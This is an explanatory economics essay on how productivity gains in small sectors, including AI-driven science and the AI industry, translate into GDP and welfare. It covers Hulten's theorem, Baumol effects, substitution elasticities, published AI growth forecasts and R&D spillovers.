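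### A limit on welfare as well as GDP

In the model, the theorem applies to how well off people are as well as to GDP, because the two are the same. The derivation starts from what goods are worth to the people who consume them, and it uses market prices only because they measure that worth. Baqaee and Farhi therefore describe total output in their model as the correct measure of a household's "standard of living".

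While the assumptions hold, a sector's sales limit its effect on welfare as tightly as its effect on GDP. Doubling productivity in a sector whose sales equal 2 per cent of GDP benefits people about as much as a 1.4 per cent rise in income.

Consumer surplus does not by itself create an exception. If the price of the $100 medical test described earlier falls gradually to $1, a chain-weighted index records each year's reduction as a gain for everyone who was already buying the test. For a patient who was willing to pay $100, these gains add up to the full $99. But the index cannot record the surplus that a new product brings when it first goes on sale.

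Anyone who argues that AI-driven science could greatly improve welfare without much economic growth therefore has to identify an assumption that fails. For example, the benefit may have no market price, or the price index may miss an improvement in quality. The low sales share of medicines cannot explain the difference on its own, because it would limit both welfare gains and growth.

### Forecasts of AI's effect

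Economists who forecast the effect of AI often apply Hulten's theorem to tasks instead of industries. They treat all the tasks that AI makes cheaper as one sector, whose weight is the cost of those tasks as a share of GDP. The rise in TFP is that weight times the average percentage saving in cost.

Acemoglu (2024) used this method in *The simple macroeconomics of AI* to challenge much larger forecasts, such as a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI would raise US productivity growth by 1.5 percentage points a year. He estimated that AI could affect 20 per cent of US labour tasks, weighted by wages, and would be profitable to use in 23 per cent of those. Together, these profitable tasks form a "sector" with about 4.6 per cent of GDP. He took an average labour cost saving of 27 per cent from two experiments, with customer service staff and professional writers. This is equal to 14.4 per cent of total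 costs, because labour is only part of them. Multiplying 4.6 per cent by 14.4 per cent gives a rise in TFP of 0.66 per cent over ten years, or about 0.06 percentage points a year.

Acemoglu then lowered the figure to at most 0.53 per cent because the experiments covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn. For harder tasks, where success is difficult to measure, he assumed gains only a quarter as large. GDP would rise more than TFP because of extra investment, by 0.93 to 1.16 per cent in his main estimate before the adjustment for harder tasks. He points out that the additional GDP from this investment does not add to welfare, because people give up consumption to pay for it.

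Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, put different numbers into the same formula and got a TFP gain ten times as large, 0.68 percentage points a year. They took the share of tasks affected, 60 per cent, from a study that judges exposure by the abilities a job requires. They noted that Acemoglu's figure for the share of exposed tasks where AI is profitable, 23 per cent, came from research on computer vision at current costs. If the cost of computing keeps falling by 22 per cent a year, that share will reach about half within ten years. Including an experiment with programmers raised the average saving to 40 per cent. Other defensible inputs gave gains from 0.07 to 1.24 points a year.

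*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) estimated a productivity gain of about 20 per cent over a decade. In its experiment, more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did professional tasks either unaided or with one of 13 AI models. Those with AI earned 81 per cent more base pay per minute because they finished faster, and each year of progress in the models cut task time by a further 8 per cent. Merali extended this trend five years, to the midpoint of the decade, and projected an average productivity gain of 175 per cent. He also assumed that using AI would be profitable for every exposed task, because running a model costs very little compared with a professional's wages.

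The table shows the inputs to the three estimates. For comparability, it uses the labour share of 0.57 from the working-paper version of Acemoglu's study, which gave a slightly higher result than the published version.

| | Tasks exposed to AI | Exposed tasks where AI pays | Gain per task | Labour share | TFP gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 19.9% | 23% | 27% | 0.57 | 0.7% |
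| Aghion and Bunel | 60% | 50% | 40% | 0.57 | 6.8% |
| Merali | 19.9% | 100% | 175% | 0.57 | 19.9% |

Aghion and Bunel's estimate is higher than Acemoglu's mostly because they think AI will affect more of the economy. Their share of exposed tasks is three times as large, and their share where using AI is profitable is about twice as large, while their gain per task is only one and a half times as large. Merali uses the same share of exposed tasks as Acemoglu but assumes a larger gain per task, which multiplies Acemoglu's estimate by 6.5. Merali's assumption about profitability multiplies it by a further 4.3.

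Acemoglu's 23 per cent now looks too low. A computer vision system often has to be built for a particular workplace, but an office worker can use a general-purpose chatbot at once for a few dollars. Changing only the 23 per cent to 100 per cent would raise his estimate to about 3 per cent over ten years, or 0.3 points a year.

Merali's 175 per cent is a productivity gain, but the formula uses a cost saving, which cannot exceed 100 per cent. Someone who is 2.75 times as productive finishes a task in 36 per cent of the time, which saves 64 per cent. The exposed tasks have a weight of 11.3 per cent of GDP (0.199 × 0.57), and the effect on output depends on how that weight changes as the tasks become cheaper. If the economy needs these tasks in fixed proportion to all others, output rises by 7.8 per cent. If they keep the same share of spending, it rises by 12.2 per cent. A rise of 19.9 per cent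 requires an elasticity of substitution of 2, meaning that spending shifts strongly towards the tasks that AI does well. That is possible, but Merali gives no evidence for it. Even the lowest figure, 7.8 per cent, is more than ten times Acemoglu's.

The experiment could overstate or understate the gains from AI. The tasks took about 26 minutes on average, and the gains were small and statistically uncertain for tasks that involved several steps with other software. But participants had only a text chatbot with little access to tools, so the results are weak evidence about AI agents that can carry out long tasks by themselves. The participants may also have held the models back. The best models scored above 6 out of 7 alone, while people using AI averaged about 4.3 regardless of how good their model was.

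Other forecasts fall between these extremes. Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) used 100,000 conversations, in which Claude estimated that it had cut the time for each task by about 80 per cent. From this, Anthropic estimated that AI would add 1.8 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth, but it roughly halved that figure after counting the tasks at which Claude fails, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half*. According to *AI Economics* (2026), Anthropic and Acemoglu use the same formula and differ mainly in the gain per task. *Miracle or Myth*, a study for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), modelled the links between industries and estimated 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points of TFP growth a year.

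The estimates by Acemoglu, Aghion and Bunel, and Merali all leave out faster scientific discovery. Acemoglu says AI might have revolutionary effects through protein folding and new crystal structures, but sets these aside because he thinks such large-scale advances are unlikely within ten years. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that this omits the most important channel. Aghion and Bunel accept that AI could raise growth permanently by helping to produce ideas, but say the effect is hard to quantify. Merali suggests that his estimate may be a lower bound because it omits this effect. The formula could include faster discovery if someone knew how much it would raise productivity in each sector, but experiments with office tasks cannot measure that.

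### Measured contributions so far

Economists can also use official statistics to see which sectors have contributed to growth. Chad Syverson of the University of Chicago did this in *Understanding AI and Productivity* (2026), a paper for the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington research organisation. He multiplied each US sector's labour productivity growth by its share of all hours worked, and compared the results for 2007–19 and 2019–25. He then checked whether contributions had risen more in sectors where more firms had adopted AI.

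Sectors that used more AI tended to have larger rises in productivity growth, but the relationship was weak enough to be due to chance. Retail was the main exception, with a large rise in productivity growth but little use of AI. Without retail, the correlation is more than twice as strong, though Syverson warns against dropping an inconvenient observation from so small a sample.

Syverson also weights industries by their share of hours worked, where Hulten uses sales as a share of GDP. Shares of hours suit a calculation about output per hour, but they give little weight to industries with high sales per worker, such as software and pharmaceuticals. If a sector has sales equal to 2 per cent of GDP but only 0.5 per cent of hours, a 10 per cent productivity gain counts as 0.05 per cent by Syverson's method and 0.2 per cent by Hulten's. Syverson's figures may therefore understate the contribution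 of some of the sectors that use AI most.

Labour productivity across the US economy has grown by about 2.2 per cent a year since mid-2022, up from about 1.5 per cent in the 2010s. If the faster growth lasted for a decade, GDP per person would end up about 7 per cent higher than otherwise. The increase is close to the one Aghion and Bunel predicted AI would bring to total factor productivity, but Syverson doubts that AI alone started it, because it began when investment in AI was still small. More people were also changing jobs and starting businesses at the time.

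The official figures may be understating AI's contribution for now. When a company pays staff to reorganise its work around AI, statisticians count the cost but not the value of the better organisation, so measured productivity falls at first. Later, this uncounted asset helps the company produce more, and measured productivity rises faster than true productivity. Syverson and his colleagues call this pattern the productivity J-curve, and they found that with earlier technologies the understatement could last well over a decade.

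## Why fast-improving sectors lose weight in the economy

In 1967, the economist William Baumol observed that sectors with rapid productivity growth tend to shrink as a share of GDP, while sectors that improve slowly take up more of it. This is now called the Baumol effect. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, give farming and manufacturing as examples of sectors that have shrunk. They conclude that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

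The effect works through wages and prices. Suppose factory workers become twice as productive, while a barber still gives 15 haircuts a day. Factories can pay more, and barbershops have to match them or lose their staff, so haircuts become more expensive relative to shirts. If people still want haircuts, they spend a larger share of their money on them. Nobody is worse off, because people work as many hours as before to pay for a haircut and fewer to pay for a shirt. But each further improvement in making shirts matters less, because shirts now make up a smaller share of spending.

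Over time this can slow an economy greatly. Suppose half of all spending initially goes on goods whose productivity rises 4 per cent a year, and half on services whose productivity never improves. Suppose also that the two are complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. At first the economy grows 2 per cent a year. After 50 years, the goods' share of spending has fallen to 27 per cent and growth to 1.1 per cent. After a century, the figures are 12 per cent and 0.5 per cent. Even though the productivity of goods keeps rising 4 per cent a year, total output approaches four times its original level but never reaches it.

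### What a tenfold improvement adds

The size of the effect is easiest to calculate when labour is the only input and moves freely between sectors. Suppose a sector with a share s of all spending becomes m times as productive.

Wages are the same everywhere, so the sector's price falls to 1/m of its old level relative to other prices. If the elasticity of substitution is e, people buy mᵉ times as much of its product relative to everything else. Relative spending on the product is the new quantity times the new price, so it changes by a factor of mᵉ × 1/m, or m^(e−1). The sector's new share of spending is therefore

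s·m^(e−1) / (1 − s + s·m^(e−1)).

The cost of living falls too. With a constant elasticity, the price index that measures it becomes (1 − s + s·m^(e−1))^(1/(1−e)) times its old level. People earn the same wages as before, so what they can buy rises in inverse proportion, and total output is multiplied by

(1 − s + s·m^(e−1))^(1/(e−1)).

The formula divides by zero when e is exactly 1, but its result approaches mˢ as e approaches 1. Baqaee and Farhi show that the formula also holds in economies with complicated supply chains, as long as all the elasticities are equal and the improvement makes the sector's own workers more productive.

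The table applies the formula to a sector with 2 per cent of spending.

| Elasticity | Sector's share after a tenfold improvement | Output gain, tenfold | Output gain, hundredfold | Output gain, unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 1.8% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.6% | 2.8% | 3.7% | 4.1% |
| 0.9 | 1.6% | 4.2% | 7.7% | 22% |
| 1 | 2.0% | 4.7% | 9.6% | no limit |
| 2 | 16.9% | 18% | 198% | no limit |

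With an elasticity of 0, people want all goods in fixed proportions. If 2 of every 100 workers are in the sector, a tenfold improvement in productivity lets 0.2 workers make what 2 made before. The other 1.8 take jobs elsewhere, and the economy can produce 1.8 per cent more of everything. Even an infinite improvement could free only the remaining 0.2.

An elasticity of 1 keeps the sector's share constant, so Hulten's theorem gives the right answer however large the improvement. Above 1, spending moves towards the sector and its effect on output grows. The elasticity matters little for small improvements, since a 10 per cent gain in productivity adds about 0.2 per cent to output in every row. But a tenfold gain adds ten times as much to output in the last row as in the first.

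The effect on annual growth also changes as the sector improves. If the tenfold improvement takes ten years, the sector's productivity rises about 26 per cent a year. In the first year this adds 0.46 percentage points to economic growth, whatever the elasticity. By the tenth year it adds only 0.15 points if the elasticity is 0.5, but 3.9 points if the elasticity is 2.

### Infinite software

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Charles Jones applies similar reasoning to software, which makes up about 2 per cent of US GDP. He calculates that an infinite supply of software would make the country only 2 per cent richer, because people would at some point have all the software they could use, and the scarcity of everything else would limit what they could produce. Jones calls the tasks that stay scarce "weak links". The idea goes back to Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring model, named after the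 rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

The calculation comes from Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* They suppose that the output of some tasks becomes infinite while the output of all other tasks stays as it was. Total output is then multiplied by

(1 / (1 − s))^(e/(1−e)).

With an elasticity of 0.5, this simplifies to 1/(1 − s), which is 1.02 for software, a gain of about 2 per cent. The gain is 0.9 per cent with Jones and Tonetti's preferred elasticity of 0.3, and about 6 per cent with an elasticity of 0.75.

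The earlier formula gave a limit of 4.1 per cent at an elasticity of 0.5, about twice Jones and Tonetti's. The difference comes from what happens to the people who used to produce software. Jones and Tonetti hold the output of other tasks fixed, so in effect these people stop working. In the earlier formula they take other jobs, which raises the share of the workforce outside software from 98 to 100 per cent. This multiplies output by a further 1/(1 − s), or 1.0204, and 1.0204 × 1.0204 is 1.041.

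The formulas' results differ by only two percentage points for software, but by much more for larger parts of the economy. Jones and Tonetti also consider AI that does all cognitive work with infinite productivity, and they assume that this work accounts for a third of GDP. With an elasticity of 0.3, their formula gives a gain of 19 per cent, which Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) also reports. If all the workers AI replaced moved to other tasks and were as productive as the people already doing them, the gain would be 78 per cent. Spread over 30 years, a 19 per cent gain adds about 0.6 percentage points a year to growth, and a 78 per cent gain adds about 1.9.

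The lower figure is closer to what would happen at first, since an accountant cannot become an electrician in a month. Over several decades it is too low, because it assumes much of the workforce never finds other useful work. The higher figure is probably too high even over that period. Conversable Economist points out that AI cannot create more land or natural resources, so extra workers in farming or mining would add less than those already there.

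### Losing an input and gaining more of it

Complementarity makes losses larger as well as gains smaller. Baqaee and Farhi show this by adding a second term to Hulten's theorem. For the one-input economy, their approximation is

change in ln Y ≈ s·a + ½(e − 1)·s(1 − s)·a²,

where a is ln m, the logarithm of the change in the sector's productivity. The first term is Hulten's theorem. The second accounts for the change in the sector's share, and it is negative whenever the elasticity is below 1. Since a² is positive for both gains and losses, the second term reduces the benefit of an improvement and adds to the cost of a setback. If the productivity of a sector with 2 per cent of spending doubles, Hulten's theorem alone gives a gain of 1.4 per cent. With an elasticity of 0.5, the second term lowers this to 1.2 per cent.

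The asymmetry is larger when labour cannot move between sectors. The formula then has (1 − 1/e) in place of (e − 1), so at an elasticity of 0.1 the second term is ten times as large. The approximation is poor for such large changes, so the next table uses the exact formulas, again for a sector with 2 per cent of spending.

| Sector's productivity | Elasticity 0.5, labour moves | Elasticity 0.5, labour fixed | Elasticity 0.1, labour moves | Elasticity 0.1, labour fixed |
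|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times as high | +2.8% | +1.8% | +2.0% | +0.2% |
| Doubles | +1.2% | +1.0% | +1.0% | +0.2% |
| Halves | −1.6% | −2.0% | −1.9% | −24% |
| Falls to a tenth | −8.1% | −15% | −13% | −85% |

The last column describes something like a sudden loss of electricity. Most activities need electricity and have no quick replacement for it, and nobody can build new power stations in a week. Doubling the supply would help little at first, because factories and homes already have enough electricity to run their equipment. If people have time to move into the damaged sector, they can make up for most of the loss, and halving the sector's productivity reduces output by 1.9 per cent instead of 24 per cent.

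Baqaee and Farhi find the same pattern in a simulation of US industries. Oil and gas has about the same sales as retail, but a large fall in its productivity reduces output far more than an equal fall in retail. Nearly every industry uses energy, so consumers cannot avoid the shortage by buying different products. A fall in an individual industry's productivity also reduces output more than an equally large rise increases it. Ordinary fluctuations therefore lower average output by 0.2 to 1.3 per cent, depending on the assumptions.

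The second term also explains why Baqaee and Farhi's estimate of the damage from the 1970s oil shocks is almost three times what Hulten's theorem gives. By 1980 oil production had fallen about 13 per cent below its trend. The theorem multiplies this fall by oil's share of world GDP before the shocks, 1.8 per cent, whereas Baqaee and Farhi multiply it by the average of the shares before and after, 4.7 per cent.

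For medicine, this means the harm from losing a treatment is a poor guide to the benefit of having more of it. If antibiotics stopped working, many operations would become too dangerous to perform, and the damage would far exceed what people spend on antibiotics. Making existing antibiotics ten times cheaper to produce would change much less. A new drug for a disease that doctors cannot treat is different, because it supplies something that was missing.

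### How large the effect has been

Baqaee and Farhi measured the Baumol effect in the United States by adding up the productivity growth of all industries from 1948 to 2014. TFP rose 68 per cent when they updated the industries' weights every year, but would have risen 87 per cent if the weights had stayed at their 1948 values. The shift towards slow-growing industries therefore took about 20 percentage points off cumulative growth, which is two or three tenths of a percentage point a year.

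This estimate does not separate the effect of prices from other reasons the weights changed. For example, people who become richer may spend a larger share of their income on schools or health care even if prices stay the same. The estimate also assumes that each industry would have improved just as fast if the weights had stayed constant.

Uneven progress can also hold back the industries that buy from fast-improving sectors. Acemoglu, Autor and Patterson (2023), in *Bottlenecks*, found that US industries had slower productivity growth when their suppliers improved at very different rates. For instance, a car maker gains little from much better chips if batteries have hardly changed. They attribute a substantial part of the slowdown in US productivity growth since the 1970s to increasingly uneven progress.

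Computers are the most extreme case of rapid improvement. A desktop computer today has about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet income per person has kept growing at about 2 per cent a year. One reason, according to Jones, is that people still have to decide which matrix to invert, even though computers can do the inversion almost instantly.

Jones and Tonetti report that the income owners earn from computers rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 per cent of US private business income during the boom of the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 per cent. They take the fall in this share as evidence of an elasticity below 1.

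The fall is small, though, for such a large drop in price. If computing has become 100 times cheaper since 2000, a decline in its share from 4.3 to 3.0 per cent implies an elasticity of about 0.92. With Jones and Tonetti's figure of 0.3, the share would have fallen below 0.2 per cent. They would probably reply that the 0.3 applies to a fixed set of tasks, and that computing has kept its share up because computers are now used for new ones. That is plausible, but the lower elasticity would then apply only to a technology that stops gaining new uses.

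Other estimates depend on what economists compare. Drawing on earlier studies, Baqaee and Farhi use an elasticity of 0.9 between the products that consumers buy from different industries. They use almost zero between the materials that a firm buys, because a firm cannot easily replace one material with another, as with a bakery's flour. Jones and Tonetti base their 0.3 on estimates of how easily firms can replace workers with machines. Most of those estimates lie between 0.3 and 0.7, and Jones and Tonetti treat them as upper limits.

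None of these figures is specific to medicines. Patients and insurers are final buyers, which suggests a value nearer 0.9, but an individual patient's need for insulin hardly changes with its price, which suggests a lower one. For a sector with 2 per cent of spending, about the size of retail drugs, a tenfold improvement adds 2.3 per cent to total output if the value is 0.3 and 4.2 per cent if it is 0.9, a difference of only 1.9 percentage points.

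### Workers moving to slower sectors

Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026) applied this kind of model to AI in *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*. They projected productivity gains for 65 US industries and estimated that AI could add up to 0.9 percentage points a year to TFP growth over the next decade. Their 2024 study, *Miracle or Myth*, had estimated 0.25 to 0.6 points.

The newer projection assumes that AI makes people 30 per cent more productive at the tasks it can help with. This is cautious compared with the average gain of 37 per cent in the seven experiments that Filippucci and colleagues review. Some of those experiments measured time saved, and when Filippucci and colleagues convert all the results to extra output, the average rises to 57 per cent.

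They expect the largest gains in services that depend on knowledge and the smallest in manual work, so AI could produce its own Baumol effect. They find that this effect stays small if consumers switch readily between different industries' products, or if workers and capital can move freely.

The second condition may seem odd because people often blame the Baumol effect on workers moving into slow-growing industries. Filippucci and colleagues show that this explanation is wrong. It draws support from a common method that splits productivity growth into improvements within industries and the effect of workers moving between them. The effect of these moves has usually been negative, but the method leaves out changes in relative prices.

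Suppose 50 people make goods and 50 provide services, each producing one unit that sells for $1, and the elasticity of substitution between goods and services is 0.5. Productivity in making goods then quadruples.

| | Workers stay where they are | Workers move |
|---|---|---|
| People making goods | 50 | 33 |
| People providing services | 50 | 67 |
| Goods produced | 200 | 133 |
| Services produced | 50 | 67 |
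| Output at the old prices | $250 | $200 |
| Price of goods relative to services | 1/16 | 1/4 |
| Goods' share of spending | 20% | 33% |
| Real output (100 before the change) | 160 | 178 |

When 17 workers move from goods to services, real output, which measures how well the whole mix of goods and services meets people's wants, is 11 per cent higher than if nobody had moved. The move appears to lower output by $50 at the old prices, but those prices overstate the value of extra goods. If everyone stayed in place, goods would become so plentiful that their relative price would fall to a sixteenth of its old level, and people would prefer fewer goods and more services.

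With an elasticity of 1, output would have doubled to 200 and no workers would have needed to move. Output falls short of this because goods and services are complements, and moving workers reduces the shortfall from 40 to 22. Rules that tied workers to the fastest-improving industry would therefore slow growth. If AI made pharmaceutical chemists ten times as productive, the country would probably gain more if some of them became doctors or engineers than if they all kept designing molecules.

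### Turning complements into substitutes

The elasticity also depends on what a technology can do. A drug taken after heart surgery is a complement to the surgery, but a drug that makes the surgery unnecessary is a substitute for it. The elasticity can also depend on how broadly economists define a sector. Baqaee and Farhi note that industries are mostly complements, whereas firms within an industry are mostly substitutes. A drug company that uses AI well can take sales from its rivals and grow rapidly, even while the drug industry shrinks relative to GDP.

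An invention that replaces another sector's work effectively raises s, the share of the economy that improves, which can matter more than a larger improvement in the original sector. With an elasticity of 0.5, a tenfold improvement in 2 per cent of the economy raises output by 2.8 per cent, and even an infinite improvement would raise it by only 4.1 per cent. If the tenfold improvement spreads to 6 per cent of the economy, output rises by 8.7 per cent. AI that finds drugs even faster would do less for GDP than AI that finds drugs that replace hospital stays and nursing care, which cost far more than medicines.

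Past growth seems to have depended heavily on automation spreading to more tasks. In Jones and Tonetti's model, machines and people are substitutes within each task, while different tasks are complements. Machines improve much faster than people, so the economy gains when machines take over more tasks. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if US businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, their TFP growth up to 2023 would have been 87 per cent lower.

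That estimate relies on ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, which Jones and Tonetti used to list the tasks in each sector and judge when machines had taken them over. The result is sensitive to those judgements. In their main estimate, machines improve at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, but if automation was half as fast as ChatGPT reported, this minimum falls to 0.1 points. The general conclusion is easier to accept than the figure of 87 per cent, because even infinitely good 1950s machinery could not have booked a flight or read an X-ray.

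In Aghion and colleagues' model, cheaper machines reduce the automated sectors' share of GDP, while the automation of new tasks increases it. If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, these effects can balance, and the economy can grow at a steady rate. In their example, workers still earn about two-thirds of GDP when machines do nearly all tasks, because the few tasks left to people are essential and expensive.

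Much of the disagreement about AI and growth is over how soon the last of those tasks will be automated. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes the two groups' disagreement largely to economists' belief in weak links. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) accepts much of Jones's analysis but predicts growth of at least 30 per cent a year by 2040, compared with 13 per cent in Jones's fastest scenario, because it expects automation to happen earlier.

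Both forecasts concern AI that can do most kinds of work. A narrow scientific tool, such as one that predicts protein structures, leaves most weak links in place. The products it helps invent can still turn complements into substitutes, but only by replacing things people now pay for.

### The AI industry as a test

AI is itself a small, fast-improving sector. *Where is AI in GDP statistics?*, a 2026 paper by economists at the University of Virginia, Anthropic and the Bank of Canada, values the US "AI economy" at about $250 billion in 2025, or roughly 0.8 per cent of GDP, according to the newsletter Import AI. The paper also estimates that the sector's output, adjusted for quality, is growing by about 2,600 per cent a year, or 27-fold. Prices for a given level of AI capability are falling almost as fast as output is rising, so revenue grows far more slowly than output.

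Falling prices have not yet made the AI sector shrink relative to the economy. US spending on computing for AI grew about 2.4-fold each year, from $37 billion in 2023 to $90 billion in 2024 and $219 billion in 2025. If spending rises 2.4-fold while output rises 27-fold, the price per unit falls by about 91 per cent. These figures imply an elasticity of roughly 1.4, which would make AI a substitute for other things people buy.

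That estimate is crude. Spending would have risen even at constant prices, because companies build data centres years ahead of expected demand and many customers are using AI for the first time. Computers' share of income also rose in the late 1990s before it began to fall.

The sector's small size only partly explains why its growth is so hard to see in GDP. If the AI economy has grown in dollar terms as fast as spending on computing, its average weight over 2024 and 2025 was about 0.6 per cent. Multiplying this by ln 27 (3.3) gives a contribution of about 2 percentage points to growth in 2025, which is about as much as the US economy normally grows from all sources. Official statistics would show such a contribution only if their price indexes fell as fast as the paper's. Indexes that fell that fast would overstate growth unless each gain in AI capability was worth as much to buyers as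 it counts for in the paper's measure.

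## How research raises productivity in other sectors

The calculations so far count a productivity gain only in the sector where it occurs. Research may also raise productivity in other sectors, because many people can use the same idea at once. If one factory burns a tonne of coal, no other factory can burn it, but a thousand factories can follow the same recipe for a catalyst. Economists call goods like the recipe non-rival.

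When the Hubble Space Telescope sent back blurred pictures, scientists sharpened them with existing image-processing algorithms, which doctors later adopted for early medical screening. Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci (2026), in *Bridging Distant Ideas*, use this as an example of how new knowledge comes from combining old ideas. Telescope sales do not include any of the medical benefit.

Economists call benefits like these spillovers, and they are the most serious objection to judging research by the size of its sector. Hulten's formula leaves them out unless someone adds them sector by sector. If spillovers are large enough, a field with tiny sales could have a large effect on GDP.

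### Medicines and materials

A medicine is mostly a final product, so it raises output in other industries only if it helps patients work more. A better battery, catalyst or semiconductor material goes into the products of many industries, and other firms use those products to make something else.

When an input's producers become more productive, the gain to world output depends on the input's sales, and having many users does not by itself make that gain larger. Suppose chip makers spend $5 billion a year on an insulating material. Chip sales are $500 billion, and the chips go into goods worth $5 trillion, the figures Elliott and Jackson use for integrated circuits. If the material's producers become 10 per cent more productive, the world gains $0.5 billion, however many products the chips go into.

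Suppose researchers use AI to find a new material that costs the same but lets chip factories produce 10 per cent more computing power from the same inputs. The table shows possible effects. The percentages are assumptions, and the second and third rows leave out savings from cheaper chips because the first row already counts them.

| Where productivity rises | Annual sales or output | Assumed gain | Extra output |
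|---|---|---|---|
| Chip making | $500 billion | 10% | $50 billion |
| Goods redesigned around better chips | $5 trillion | 1% | $50 billion |
| The whole economy, as firms use those goods to reorganise their work | $100 trillion | 0.1% | $100 billion |
| Total | | | $200 billion |

The total benefit is 40 times what chip makers spend on the material. If the producer could charge everyone for the full benefit, sales of the material would rise by $200 billion and its weight in the economy would reflect its importance. But the producer cannot charge a delivery company that uses a faster computer to plan better routes.

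A new drug that raised the real output of the US retail medicines industry by 10 per cent would add about $47 billion, nearly as much as the gain in chip making. The drug would have no effects equivalent to those in the other two rows of the table.

Even counting all three rows, the new material gives world output a one-time increase of only 0.2 per cent. The world would need five such discoveries every year to grow one percentage point faster.

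Drug research can also help other companies through the knowledge it produces. *Heterogeneous Peer Effects with Endogenous Network Formation* (2026) estimates how much total R&D across a network of firms would increase if tax changes made R&D 1 per cent cheaper for one of them. The firms with the largest effects were concentrated in computers and communications, chemicals, and drugs and medical products. However, the additional R&D at other firms may not raise their productivity, and many of the links could be between firms in the same field.

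### From steam engines to software

Even technologies that spread to most industries started with small effects. In *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation*, Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2025) divide a technology's contribution to labour productivity into two parts. The production effect is productivity growth in the industry that makes the technology, multiplied by that industry's weight in the economy. The use effect is growth in the amount of the technology per hour worked, multiplied by the share of national income that its owners earn from it.

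Between 1760 and 1800, steam engine making had a weight of 0.2 per cent, and income from the engines was 0.1 per cent of total income. Productivity in making them rose 3 per cent a year, and steam power per hour worked rose 4 per cent a year. Steam therefore added 0.002 × 3 + 0.001 × 4, or 0.01 percentage points a year, to productivity growth. By 1830–60 the two weights had risen to 3.4 and 0.85 per cent, and steam added 0.29 points a year. Information technology in the United States, which already had weights of 1.4 and 3.3 per cent, added 0.67 points a year between 1973 and 1995.

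Software had a larger weight before modern AI arrived. The industries that produce it make up about 6 per cent of US business output outside farming. From 2017 to 2024, their productivity rose 5.6 per cent a year, which added 0.37 percentage points to annual labour productivity growth (the production effect). Software per hour worked rose nearly 10 per cent a year across the economy, which added another 0.67 points (the use effect). Together, the two effects account for half of the 2.0 per cent annual growth in labour productivity. Between 2012 and 2017, software contributed 0.4 points of the 0.8 per cent annual growth.

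Bontadini and colleagues take this as a sign that AI is already raising productivity. But the later period began five years before ChatGPT was released, and the figures cover all software, so they are closer to an upper limit on AI's contribution through software.

They also show how a sector can contribute more than its initial size suggests. One percentage point a year for seven years adds about 7 per cent to output per hour, whereas Jones and Tonetti calculated that an infinite supply of software would add only about 2 per cent to GDP. Their calculation uses a narrower definition of software and a fixed set of tasks, but companies kept finding new uses for software, and its share of income rose from 4.9 to 6.9 per cent. Some of the 7 per cent came from heavy investment in software, which companies had to pay for.

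For the future, Bontadini and colleagues suppose that AI speeds up the production of all the knowledge that businesses invest in, including software, R&D, design and marketing. They call this the upstream sector, and the industries that use its output are downstream. If upstream productivity grows a percentage points a year faster than productivity elsewhere, the long-run addition to labour productivity growth is

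a × w + a × w / L,

where w is the upstream sector's share of output and L is the share of output paid to workers. The first term is the production effect. The second is the use effect, which arises because firms use more knowledge as it becomes cheaper. For the United States, they take w as 0.15, L as 0.6 and a as 2.5, which gives 0.375 + 0.625 = 1.0 points a year. For Europe, with a smaller upstream sector and a smaller productivity lead, they get about 0.3 points.

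The US estimate depends heavily on the 2.5. Productivity grew faster in software than in the rest of the business economy, by 2.1 points a year in 2012–17 and by 4.7 points in 2017–24. Bontadini and colleagues attribute the whole increase in this gap to AI and assume that marketing, design and laboratory research will speed up as much as software did. If R&D alone sped up that much, at about 3.4 per cent of GDP, the formula would give 0.23 points. But they leave out spillovers, which could make the true effect larger.

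### How much growth comes from research

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025) that R&D contributes less to growth than most people think, even counting its spillovers. They start from an official estimate that private R&D added about 0.2 percentage points a year to US TFP growth between 1988 and 2022. In that period, TFP grew by about 0.8 per cent a year and labour productivity by about 1.9 per cent.

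Public R&D is only about a quarter of all R&D spending, but it probably has larger spillovers. A study by Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023) implies that it accounts for about a quarter of TFP growth, or another 0.2 points. Public and private R&D together would then account for 0.4 points, which is half of TFP growth and about 20 per cent of labour productivity growth. Additional capital per hour of work explains around half of labour productivity growth. Better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing knowledge explain much of the rest.

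Erdil and Barnett conclude that AI will create more value by doing ordinary work than by doing research. They estimate that 1 per cent more labour raises US output by about 0.6 per cent, probably around five times as much as 1 per cent more R&D does. This implies that 1 per cent more R&D raises output by about 0.12 per cent, an elasticity of 0.12.

They concede that a technology that fully automated R&D, and did nothing else, would probably add at least a few percentage points to annual growth. But they expect AI to reach that stage only after it can do most other jobs, because research involves much more than reasoning. They judged that only six of 14 tasks that medical scientists perform required abstract reasoning alone. AI agents have since learned to do more of the planning and analysis on that list, but someone still has to prepare tissue samples and handle toxic materials.

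Estimates by Bloom and colleagues (2020) imply a higher elasticity of about 0.3. Erdil and Barnett object that this figure assumes, without support, that R&D drives all TFP growth. They add that even at 0.3, R&D would be only about as important as capital and half as important as labour.

Both elasticities are well above R&D's 3.4 per cent share of GDP. The table compares the eventual gains in output from different increases in research. In the first column of results, R&D is treated like any other sector with a constant 3.4 per cent share, as in Hulten's theorem.

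| Increase in effective research | R&D as an ordinary sector | Elasticity of 0.12 | Elasticity of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 2.4% | 9% | 23% |
| Tenfold | 8% | 32% | 100% |
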